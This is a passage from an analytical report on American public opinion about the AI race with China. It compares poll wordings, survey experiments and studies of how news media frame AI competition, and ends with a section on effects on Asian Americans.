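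In a May 2026 survey, American Compass told respondents that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips, gave them arguments for and against selling chips to China, and then offered a compromise. In response, 58% wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would allow only chips a year or two behind the best, and 9% would sell the most advanced. The think tank supports a complete ban on selling advanced chips to China, but it published its questions in full, and its summary of the case for selling is fair.

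AIPI's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) asked 1,023 likely voters in June about three bills in Congress, describing each in one sentence. The Chip Security Act would make exporters check for signs that their chips were reaching banned countries, the MATCH Act would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more oversight of exports. Support ranged from 60% to 66% and opposition from 13% to 15%, while 21% to 24% weren't sure. AIPI did not ask whether respondents had already heard of the bills, but probably few had.

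Still, the results of all three polls lean the same way. Majorities of both parties favoured the bills, and in a separate question 64% of AIPI's respondents put national security before helping American companies sell more chips and technology, while 25% chose sales. People can sincerely believe that a country should not sell its best technology to a rival even if they don't know what Nvidia makes, but they probably don't know enough to judge whether their government follows that principle.

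In May 2026, US officials were letting Chinese companies buy some advanced chips. Of the options in American Compass' survey, this was closest to the compromise, which a third of respondents chose. Another 58% wanted a complete ban, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they knew that some sales were allowed.

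## How answers change with the wording and with the argument offered

A person who has never heard of Nvidia may still have a settled opinion about competing with China. Pollsters can test this by changing the wording of a question or by giving people a short argument to read first. People with settled opinions should answer much the same way each time, while people who form an opinion on the spot will rely on what the pollster has just told them. If the totals swing widely, many people's opinions are probably weak or depend on details that most polls leave out. Steady totals would not prove that opinions were settled, because individuals can switch sides in both directions, as Converse found.

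### An experiment from 2018

Zhang and Dafoe ran the first experiment on this subject in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults, all of whom read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Everyone else also read one of three short articles, assigned at random.

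The nationalist article said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, and quoted a leaked memo claiming that China had the basic components for winning. The war-risk article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand, causing accidents that could escalate to the use of nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity article repeated the passage about accidents word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could also do good if people managed it properly.

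Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

| Article | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
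|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk article had a detectable effect, and only on military investment. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online version of the chapter, the researchers describe this as a 27% decrease in agreement. That sounds dramatic, but the share who agreed fell by just 3 percentage points. The 27% seems to refer to the average rating, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving out people who did not know, the published answers give these averages:

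control: (2 × 23.4 + 26.0 − 8.9 − 2 × 4.9) / 86.7 ≈ 0.62

war risk: (2 × 18.3 + 27.9 − 12.9 − 2 × 6.9) / 87.6 ≈ 0.43

The average fell by about 30%, close to the published figure, but on a scale four points long it moved by only 0.19.

Even that result may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and at 95% confidence each has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The Hawking article's lack of effect is also odd, since it described the same danger in the same words. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference.

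The nationalist article is the closest to what politicians and executives have said since, and it did not increase support for military investment. This could mean that people's views were firm. However, everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had just read that an arms race was beginning, which introduced the race frame, the idea that AI is a contest one country will win. The experiment therefore compares arguments within that frame and cannot show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned a race. A few sentences also have limited power to persuade, and Zhang and Dafoe suggested trying opinion articles or videos instead.

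### Why many people agreed with both statements

About half of each group agreed with military investment and about half agreed with cooperation. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people who liked one statement always disliked the other and 0 that the ratings were unrelated. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a correlation of −0.12 for people who had read the war-risk article, so they were slightly more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. According to the main chapter, 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured military investment. That figure is hard to reconcile with the correlations, because if the answers were nearly unrelated, the share should have been close to half.

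Respondents could consistently agree with both statements. The United States built weapons while negotiating with the Soviet Union, and someone could reasonably think that China will bargain more seriously with a strong opponent. The format also encouraged agreement, because respondents rated each statement separately and never had to choose between them.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-offs, for example that military investment makes cooperation less likely. But whether China would react that way is disputed, so respondents who did not see a trade-off may have disagreed with the researchers rather than failed to think it through. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, majorities wanted AI to develop more slowly and also wanted it to develop faster than in China. They may also have thought the two goals were compatible.

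### Asking again after mentioning China

Answers changed much more when a pollster asked the same people the same question twice. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, a poll for America's New Majority Project, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online on 11–14 May 2024. The pollsters first asked whether respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that put limits on its development. Limits were preferred by 66% to 19%.

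The pollsters then warned that an American slowdown might put China and its ruling Communist Party ahead of everyone else in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose a Chinese lead in AI and 36% chose rapid American development. The pollsters next asked whether the party would keep an agreement to limit AI, and then repeated their opening question. Support for rapid development had risen to 33%, and support for limits had fallen to 50%.

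At least 16% of voters therefore changed their answer within a few minutes. This is strong evidence that some opinions were weakly held, but the poll had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the argument. Some people may have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. The survey also presented only one side. In a real debate, an opponent would have replied that rushing is dangerous, or that the country could keep its lead with safety rules in place.

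Limits still led by 17 points. America's New Majority Project, which advises its readers on how to use the results, says the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions but rapid development is still a minority position. That conclusion is fair, though rather unwelcome to the group, which is conservative and warns in its summary that limiting American AI may let China lead.

The argument worked on both parties. Support for rapid development rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Age made more difference:

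| Generation | Limits, before | Limits, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | −21 |
| Generation X | 65% | 46% | −19 |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| Generation Z | 55% | 53% | −2 |

The oldest voters were by far the most cautious before anyone mentioned China, but afterwards the generations were nearly alike. Other polls show a similar pattern. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll that named no rival country, 91% of baby boomers and 74% of Generation Z wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). When Fox News gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason for speed, voters over 65 were more willing than others to forge ahead. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, however, people over 60 were less worried about the speed of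 AI than people under 30. Still, older Americans' caution seems to depend more than younger Americans' on whether China comes up.

Distrust is a likely reason. In the May 2024 poll, 89% of baby boomers but only 30% of Generation Z had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement. However, careless answers could produce the same contrast, because the answers of people who click at random don't depend on distrust or on the argument offered. Some of Generation Z may have answered this way, since 16% claimed "a great deal" of trust in the party, compared with 1% of boomers.

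The overall distrust figure of 74% depends partly on the answers available. Respondents could choose a great deal of trust, some trust, no trust or "don't know". Someone with a little trust had no accurate option and may well have picked "no trust". Naming the party rather than the country probably also lowered trust. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that "the U.S. and China" could cooperate on making AI safe and trustworthy, and the average estimate was 48%. Those answers are compatible with widespread distrust, since people can think an agreement is possible and still expect China to cheat. But a poll that asked only about cooperation would have given a much more hopeful impression.

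### The Politico Poll of September 2026

Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The Blaze reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. To reduce the risks, 48% wanted to pause AI development, while 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know.

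At least 15% of the sample saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity but still did not choose a pause. Some may have thought a pause was unworkable. Others may have expected China to keep developing AI, so that a pause would leave the danger in place and put another government in charge of it.

Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% of Harris voters. When the answers about risk are added up, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate danger. Much of the difference over pausing could therefore come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

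Respondents favored a pause by 17 points, but they were divided on a question about falling behind. Politico, as quoted by Goddard, described them as "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" and added that many, especially Trump voters, gave priority to keeping a lead over other countries. The same people answered both questions, so different samples cannot explain the change. Losing the lead was a serious objection even among people who had just considered human extinction.

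Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes the Politico question as a choice between pausing more advanced models and continuing to develop them. The 48% who supported a pause is below the two-thirds that the Future of Life Institute found in 2025, but above the 30% that Quinnipiac found when it also offered a slowdown. Americans were more alarmed about AI in September 2026 than a year earlier, so the lower figures probably don't mean they had become less cautious.

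### Four ways to put the choice

In 2024, Public First asked Americans to choose between leading and being careful, and got one of the few results in which leading came first. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, 35% preferred responsible development, and 22% did not know. The table compares that question with the Fox and Axios Harris questions and with an AIPI question from June 2024, as reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

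| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025, reported by The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly, despite potential errors | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AIPI, 2024, reported by TIME | Use the American advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, through restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
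| Public First, 2024, reported by Dupont and colleagues | Develop AI responsibly, at the cost of slower progress and of "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Stay at the frontier, developing AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |

Fox's poll mentioned China and the Axios Harris poll did not, yet both found nearly the same majority for caution, so mentioning China is not enough to change the result. Fox's question mentioned China only as a reason to hurry, so respondents who chose caution were not necessarily accepting a Chinese lead.

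Public First put China in the cautious option instead. Anyone who chose responsible development also had to accept "letting other countries like China take the lead". This wording is the most likely to have affected the result. "Letting" makes the loss of the lead sound deliberate, and the question presents that loss as a consequence of caution, whereas Fox's question left respondents to imagine it. The fast option was also worded more attractively than in the other polls. "Stay at the technological frontier" suggests keeping something the country already has, while the Axios Harris wording linked speed to mistakes.

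Some of the difference comes from people who chose neither option. They made up 22% in Public First's poll and 27% in AIPI's, but almost nobody in the other two. Counting only people who picked a side narrows the gap but does not close it. Support for caution is then 77% in the Axios Harris poll, 80% in Fox's, 68% in AIPI's (50 out of 73) and 45% in Public First's (35 out of 78).

Opinion could also have changed between 2024 and 2025, but that can't explain the differences within 2024. Between May and late June of that year, caution led by 47 points when America's New Majority Project first asked its question and by 17 when it asked again. In the same weeks, caution led by 27 points in AIPI's poll and trailed by 8 in Public First's. No event in those weeks could have moved opinion so far back and forth.

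People can still hold a consistent opinion while giving different answers to different questions. Suppose a nurse wants hospitals to test AI before they use it, but would hate to see China in front. She would probably choose caution in the first three polls and the frontier in the last, without changing her mind. Part of what looks like an effect of wording is therefore an effect of the different trade-offs in the questions.

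A better test of whether opinions are settled is to compare questions that describe roughly the same drawback in different words. Polls by Napolitan News Service and Change Research in March and April 2026 both mentioned that strict rules might let China lead. Change Research found a majority for caution, while Napolitan found only 43%. Because the drawback was similar and the polls were taken close together, the gap of at least 7 points must come mostly from the samples or from the difference between asking what people prefer and asking what they think is riskier. The gap is noticeable but much smaller than the differences in the table. Many people seem to have a real preference for caution that they would give up if the drawback were large enough, without having decided how large it would have to be.

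The reasons people gave Public First support this. Those who chose the frontier gave similar answers, mostly about the danger of letting China or other countries get ahead. One man wrote, "Don't want China ahead in anything". Those who chose responsible development gave more varied reasons, including deepfakes, racial bias and robots taking over. Dupont and colleagues also showed respondents lists of arguments for each side and found almost equal agreement with all of them, and people who find both sides persuasive are easily swayed.

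### Newer tests of arguments

Politicians and executives usually make these arguments under their own names, and people may respond to the speaker. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Toscano and Stone asked voters to rate quotations without knowing who had said them. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, using a national sample and larger samples from six states.

| Speaker, hidden from respondents | Main point | Agree | Disagree |
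|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must use moral discernment | 60% | Not given |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people | 44% | Not given |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will bring enormous gains | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | Help American companies win by cutting red tape and building infrastructure | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

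More people agreed than disagreed with Sacks, but 44% did neither, a large share for an argument the White House has made so often. The Pope's call for moral discernment is hard to object to because people can support it without giving anything up. The 25-point gap between the two statements therefore does not show that people would choose care over winning. Sacks's statement also combined winning, deregulation and new data centres, and did not name China. Some of those who disagreed may have objected only to the data centres.

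Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment about candidates. Each respondent learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters nationally were roughly neutral about the other two positions, and those in the six states were more negative. These differences must come from the positions themselves, but no candidate argued that America had to beat China, so the experiment shows what voters prefer without that argument.

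Toscano and Stone's poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes a federal ban on state AI laws, found that 62% of respondents wanted states to be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and homes. TechNet, an industry association, had reported in November 2025 that 75% wanted a single national policy. Each sponsor could tell Congress that voters were on its side, but if both polls were accurate for the same public, at least 37% of voters agreed with both positions.

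Less formal tests suggest that the argument about China appeals to some groups more than others. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some liberals liked the proposed regulations but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. Changing a message could also matter more than changing its target. The claim that AI was dehumanising did much better than the claim that it was making people dumber, which did poorly because users did not think it was true of them.

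In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. We would expect the opposite if people favoured caution only because they had not thought about AI. RAND found that people more familiar with AI also placed more importance on American leadership.

### What survives every wording

None of these trade-off questions produced a majority for speed. Support was highest, at 43%, in Public First's poll, where the wording most favoured speed. In the America's New Majority Project poll, only a third of voters wanted AI developed as quickly as possible after hearing that limits could hand the lead to China. A politician could not cite any of these polls as evidence that most Americans want to race without limits.

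The size of the cautious majority depends on the wording, and so does whether a majority would give up the lead. The most extreme results allow a rough estimate of how many people could go either way. Even when caution meant letting China lead, 35% chose it, and they would presumably also choose it if it meant giving up less. About 20% preferred speed even when the question made caution seem to have no downside. That leaves about 45% whose answer depends on the question, including many who would say they don't know. The samples differ, so the true share could easily be 10 points higher or lower, but it is large enough to decide any of these polls.

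General impressions of the two countries have been much steadier. In 2018, 46% of the people Zhang and Dafoe asked about the United States rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 53% of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research. Both figures were 48% when YouGov asked a similar question in May 2026, after the release of ChatGPT and DeepSeek and eight years of talk about a race. In both years, about a quarter of respondents could not rate either country.

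YouGov interviewed different people each time, so its polls don't show whether individuals kept their opinions over those years. Only one of the polls here repeated a question to the same people, and it did so within a single interview. It shows that an argument about China can move a sixth of voters for a few minutes, but not how many of them would still have wanted faster development a month later.

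## How the news presents the competition and whether it changes minds

An argument about China can change some people's survey answers within minutes, and news outlets can repeat the same argument for years. If journalists mostly describe AI as a contest with China, even people who don't follow the subject could come to see it that way. That might explain why most Americans agree that a global competition is under way, although many can't say how the US is doing in it.

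The press could have taught people this only if journalists often described the competition as a race and readers changed their views as a result. Researchers know much more about the coverage than about its effect on readers.

### Counting a frame

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that stresses some aspects over others. A report on a new Chinese AI model can focus on cheap software for small businesses, censorship or America falling behind, and all three can be accurate. Researchers can't read millions of articles to see which frame each one uses, so they write search rules for a computer to apply.

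In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They recorded the "competition" frame wherever a mention of AI came within 20 characters of a term such as "battle", "rivalry", "arms race" or "Sputnik".

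The sentence "China and the United States are in a battle for the lead in AI" counts because 17 letters and spaces separate "battle" from "AI". The rule misses "a battle for the technological lead in AI", which means the same thing, because the gap is 31. "Google is in a battle with Amazon over AI" has a gap of 18 and also counts. The researchers included companies deliberately, defining the frame as a race between any two or more actors.

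They wrote similar rules for three other frames. The competition frame was the most common, with 1,702 uses, followed by "world without work", in which AI replaces human labour, with 688, "economic gold rush" with 670 and "killer robots" with 480. In 2020, the competition frame appeared 728 times, about as often as the other three together.

But only 3,207 articles, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four frames. Most of the rest were items such as financial reports, product advertising and articles that mentioned AI in passing. To check the rules, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles without a frame and found six that should have counted, which they considered a small number. But six in 250 is 2.4%, which would be about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 already counted. The true share could therefore be around 5%.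 The researchers don't give a similar figure for articles counted by mistake.

Even 5% of articles is a low share for a press that is said to teach people to see a race. But the count gives every article equal weight, and a front-page story about an arms race reaches far more people than an announcement about accounting software. PR Newswire, which companies pay to distribute their press releases, published 28% of all the articles on AI. It also published the most articles that used the competition frame, but only because it published so many articles overall, as the following estimates show.

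| Source | Uses of the competition frame | Share of all articles on AI | Uses per 100 articles on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 380 | 28% | 1.1 |
| Forbes | 230 | 6% | 3.1 |
| Morningstar | 111 | 8% | 1.1 |
| TheStreet.com | 109 | 6% | 1.4 |
| New York Times | 105 | 3% | 2.8 |
| PRWeb | 99 | 10% | 0.8 |
| All sources | 1,702 | 100% | 1.4 |

New York Times articles about AI were more than twice as likely as press releases to frame it as a US-China competition. So publicists did not create the pattern, although they account for much of the total. The search left out the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, which cover the rivalry closely.

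Nobody knows how many of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame were about China, which is a bigger problem for this subject. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations named in articles with the frame, US government bodies 17% and foreign governments 1.4%. Google was named most often. Much of what the rule found must have been ordinary business news about companies competing for customers and engineers.

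The frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan to lead the world in AI, then fell before levelling off. An earlier study by CSET found the same peak in about 4,000 articles from Reuters and two specialist publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It also recorded why writers used the frame. Most were explaining the state of the world, but a growing share wanted to justify a change of policy or to criticise the frame itself. The larger count doesn't separate these purposes, so an article arguing that there is no arms race in AI would count as a use of the frame.

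Imbrie and colleagues think that talk among foreign policy specialists hardened between 2012 and 2015 and then spread to general-audience outlets. The order of events fits this account, but reporters at those outlets could also have picked up the language directly from executives and politicians.

### What American and Chinese readers get

Reporting on Chinese technology is far more competitive in tone than reporting on AI in general. Researchers sorted 2,106 New York Times and Wall Street Journal reports on Chinese digital technology by frame and put 48% under competition, 25% under threat, 22% under confrontation and only 5% under cooperation. The Wall Street Journal used the competition frame more often than the New York Times (57% against 39%), and nearly half of the Journal's competition stories were about companies competing for markets.

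The difference between 48% and CSET's 1.4% comes mostly from the studies' methods. All 2,106 reports in the two-newspaper study were about China, and each had to go into one of four categories, three of them hostile or competitive. CSET's rules allowed an article to have no frame. The two-newspaper study also covers subjects such as 5G and cloud computing. Its stated period is 2016 to 2023, but the yearly counts end in 2020 and add up to the full total, so it may contain nothing from the ChatGPT era.

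Its figures on where the frames came from are more useful. Companies were the main source in 43% of the reports, governments in 31% and the general public in 1%. Three-quarters of the reports were neutral in tone. Americans who read these newspapers therefore see executives and officials describing a race but seldom a journalist arguing for one, so the news mainly passes on cues from elites. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, similarly found that articles on AI products were more positive when they included only the developers' or sellers' views, though the coverage as a whole was cautious.

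*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, using lists of terms and software that recognises the names of people, companies and places. Both newspapers described AI as powerful and versatile, but they differed on risks and conflicts. The Washington Post was more critical of the technology, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. This coverage could leave the Washington Post's readers worried about AI and the South China Morning Post's readers thinking that a country without it would be left behind.

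*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a larger and newer comparison, found a similar contrast. It used 8,924 stories about AI and, for comparison, 4,000 about other subjects, all in English and from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, wrote a one-sentence moral for every story and reduced it to two or three keywords. A report on software that rejects job applicants might get the moral that new tools need supervision, with keywords such as "caution" and "fairness".

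In North America the typical keywords were "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Words such as "progress", "cooperation" and "competitiveness" were less typical there than elsewhere. If North American news had mainly been urging its readers to win, "competitiveness" would probably have stood out. But the study did not check whether stories presented AI as a race, and a story about losing to China could easily have ended up under "risk".

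Piper and Pearman also asked whether the negative tone of North American stories had much to do with AI. About 33% of North American stories on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American stories on other subjects were negative too, so AI coverage was slightly less negative than the rest of the news. North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to have a cautionary moral, and adjusting for negative tone reduced that gap to 5.0 points. The adjustment may remove too much, because the same models classified both the tone and the moral of each story, and a story with the moral "beware" will almost always count as negative.

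The results suggest that the news has given Americans reasons for caution as well as for competition, which fits polls showing they want both. Evidence about the Chinese press is thinner. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, including work by van Noort on media aligned with the Chinese state. Their coverage was proud and optimistic in tone and hardly mentioned risk. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no preference for innovation over safety, which suggests that such coverage had not fully persuaded its audience.

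### DeepSeek and the coverage since

All these counts end before DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025. Parkin (2025) called the reaction a "media frenzy" in *Media Insights*, an analysis published on 30 January for a media-monitoring firm. Articles about DeepSeek mentioned OpenAI more often than any other rival, which means many were at least partly about one company challenging another.

Other observers saw mostly geopolitics in the coverage. The Columbia Journalism Review noted in 2025 that the investor Marc Andreessen had called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" and that much of the press treated the story the same way. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a count of articles, but it is plausible, since Andreessen's phrase would make an easy headline. Most articles about DeepSeek in both Chinese and Western outlets were neutral, though Chinese coverage was more positive overall.

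Readers can also come across the race in advertisements, which counts of articles leave out. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told Trump in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer.

There is little evidence on how the news presented the competition in 2026. The media-monitoring firm CARMA evaluated 6,006 articles on AI from 500 outlets in 45 markets, but its coverage ends in June, before the warnings and scandals of the autumn. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the news framed AI as a race during the months when Americans were paying most attention.

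The DeepSeek story dominated the news for a week, but about two weeks after the frenzy began, more than half of American voters had still never heard of the company. This is only a rough measure of how far the coverage reached, because some of those voters may have heard that "a Chinese AI" had beaten the Americans and forgotten the name. That would be enough to leave an impression of a race.

### Setting the agenda and changing opinions

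News can influence people in different ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can make them think about a subject more often, which political scientists call agenda-setting. The term comes from *The agenda-setting function of mass media* (1972), in which McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters' ranking of the issues almost matched their ranking by amount of news coverage. News can also change what people think about a subject, either by giving them new facts or by framing familiar ones differently.

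Suppose coverage of AI and China triples in a month, and the share of voters who name the competition as a top issue rises from 2% to 6%. That would be a sign of agenda-setting, but it would not show that anyone had become more eager to win, since the additional voters could want a treaty. To detect a change of opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same people about policy before and after the increase in coverage.

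Even then the news might not be the cause. Editors cover what their readers already care about, and an event such as a new chip ban can change the news and public opinion at the same time. The best test is to assign people at random to read different stories and question them again some weeks later. A weaker test is to compare similar people who happened to get different news, for example because only one of two neighbouring towns has a local paper that covers the subject.

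The evidence that news coverage puts AI policy on the public's agenda is weaker than one might expect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looks at the years after ChatGPT's release, when prominent scientists and executives repeatedly warned of disaster. In the best-known warning, the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in 2023. The warnings were widely covered, but the paper finds little strong evidence that they made the public more interested in regulating AI. It argues that extinction is too remote a danger to mobilise people. If so, the prospect of falling behind China might also fail to mobilise them, because most people would not notice it in their daily lives.

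AI mattered more to voters in autumn 2026 than it had in the spring. But there were many local fights over data centres during that period as well as national news about AI, so the increase can't be credited to the press alone.

### Does the tone of the news predict opinion?

The longest record of news and opinion concerns China in general. In *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China*, Huang, Cook and Xie (2020) used a language model to judge the tone of 267,907 New York Times articles on China from 1970 to 2019. They sorted the articles into eight topics, such as culture, democracy and the economy. They also combined 101 American surveys into a yearly measure of how favourably the public saw China, starting at zero in 1974.

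The tone of two topics in one year went a long way towards predicting public opinion in the next:

opinion = −0.791 + 3.112 × C − 1.452 × D

where C is the share of articles on Chinese culture that were positive and D is the share of articles on Chinese democracy that were negative. In 1993 these shares were 0.539 and 0.442. The formula then gives −0.791 + 1.677 − 0.642, or about 0.24, for 1994, and the actual value was 0.218. Over the whole period it accounts for 54% of the variation in opinion.

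The fit is impressive, but the researchers say it is not evidence of cause and effect. The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, for instance, would have made both the newspaper's coverage and public opinion more negative even if nobody had read the newspaper. The researchers also had fewer than 50 years of opinion to explain, and they chose the two topics out of eight that fitted best, along with the best time lag, so some pair was bound to fit fairly well.

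None of the eight topics was technology. Articles on China's economy and its place in world trade were mostly positive throughout, while many Americans were turning against trade with China. Huang and colleagues mention Trump's victory in 2016 as a sign that the public did not share the newspaper's enthusiasm for globalisation. The New York Times may therefore have had little influence on views of the economy and trade, the subject closest to the AI race, perhaps because people could judge the loss of factories for themselves.

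An analysis in The Diplomat (2025), a magazine on Asian affairs, found that Americans who rely on traditional media are more hostile to China than those who use social and online media, especially among people under 35. The analysis suggests that younger people may be more impressionable. However, people choose their own news, and young people who rely on traditional media may differ from their peers in other ways. The choice of media seems to matter less for opinions of AI itself. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and found that their trust and the ways they coped with feeling threatened by AI predicted their opinions better than their media use did.

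### Experiments with news stories

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning what people read. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* combines an experiment with an analysis of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020. Both channels increasingly presented China as a threat. Fox stressed dangers to the United States, while CNN stressed dangers to other countries, their people and international institutions. In the experiment, people who read stories about a Chinese threat became more supportive of a hawkish foreign policy, whichever kind of threat the story described. The effect was strongest among Republicans.

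These stories were not about AI, but they show that coverage can make Americans more hostile towards China, and people who trust China less have more reason to want a lead in AI. They don't show whether that hostility carries over to AI policy. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment for the Center for the Governance of AI found no sign that it does, but everyone in the experiment had read about a race, so it could not test the effect of framing AI development as one.

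Short texts about AI itself, rather than the US-China rivalry, can change people's views of the technology. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that Americans who had read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who had read about it as a "Pandora's box". Images of menacing robots from films made no difference on their own. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed an experiment that varies both the message and the person delivering it. Such a design is needed to separate the effect of a story about the US-China race from the effect of hearing it from the president, but their experiment covers racial bias, jobs and language models instead.

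*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* comes closest to testing the effect of exposure to the rivalry itself. Researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of either competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those who got a reminder were more willing to share personal data with private companies. The effect was largest among men and people with a college education, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason for the increase.

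The result is notable because AI companies need data and people are usually reluctant to give it up. It suggests that news of a race can lead people to accept a personal sacrifice to help their side, which the American polls did not measure. But respondents only said what they were willing to do. The Chinese users were also reacting partly to sanctions that a foreign government had imposed on their country's companies, and Americans reading about DeepSeek have no comparable grievance.

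Zhang and Dafoe's experiment appears to be the only published one that gave Americans stories about the AI race and then asked what their government should do about AI. Americans' ratings of the two countries' AI research hardly changed between 2018 and 2026, though they should have if years of such stories had a large effect. The stories may have sustained an impression that would otherwise have faded, or they may have reached too few people to matter, and the surveys don't show which. It is reasonable to think that the press has made the race a familiar idea, but there is much less reason to think that it has made Americans want a particular policy.

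### Effects on Asian Americans

The coverage could do harm even if it doesn't influence AI policy. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article that draws on Asian American studies, argues that talk of an AI arms race revives old fears of Asian domination. It says writers and officials often present the contest as a clash between civilisations rather than between governments. One commentator traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of its citizens, and an American general said his country's military would use AI more ethically because of its "Judeo-Christian" foundations. When the opponent is presented as a whole culture, people of Chinese descent in the United States can come to seem part of that opponent.

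The article's main historical parallel is the alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two white men from the car industry in Detroit beat Vincent Chin to death and blamed him for the loss of American jobs. He was a Chinese American draughtsman with no connection to Japan. A more recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. According to an MIT Technology Review investigation, 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

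The examples were picked from Google alerts on terms such as "AI arms race", so they don't show how many stories mention civilisations or Confucius and how many discuss only chips. The China Initiative was a response to theft of trade secrets in many industries and was not caused by AI coverage, but the article argues that the same suspicion lies behind both. It also accepts that criticism of the Chinese government, for example over its treatment of the Uyghurs, is legitimate.

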